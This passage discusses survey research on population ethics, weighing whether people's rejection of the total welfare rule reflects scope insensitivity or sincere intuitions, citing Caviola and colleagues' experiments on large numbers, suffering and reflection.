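Surveys can show which rules people would accept. This matters to a developer because a rule that most users find outrageous will be hard to defend to them, however good the argument for it. But acceptance doesn't make a rule right. Participants favoured adding people at −90 in one question and called such additions bad in another, so at least one of these popular answers must be mistaken. In *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum discussion of the study, a co-author of the study warns against basing policy on such reactions, since most people have never thought about these questions before.

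Defenders of the total rule claim that people misjudge very large numbers, and surveys also provide some evidence for this. Caviola and colleagues cite a study in which people offered roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. In another, people preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. In the table, the mean answer changed by less than 0.1 between a million people and a billion. If people hardly notice a thousandfold increase, their rejection of an enormous population is weak evidence about its value.

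However, participants may have ignored the factor of a thousand because they sincerely believe that no number of lives at 50 can match 1,000 lives at 100. They did respond to large numbers when the lives contained suffering instead of happiness. Going from a million people to a billion then moved the mean by about 0.4 towards the population with less total suffering. Caviola and Greene write in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that when utilitarianism and intuition clash, either could be wrong.

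Misjudging large numbers also can't explain the preference for 4,000 people at 60 over 6,000 at 40, because participants who calculated both totals correctly showed the same preference. Reflection moved people towards the total in the experiments that tested it, which gives defenders of the total rule some support. But in the table's experiment, the question stated the average, while participants had to multiply to get the total. Caviola and colleagues warn that quick answers might favour the total if it were the easier number to see.
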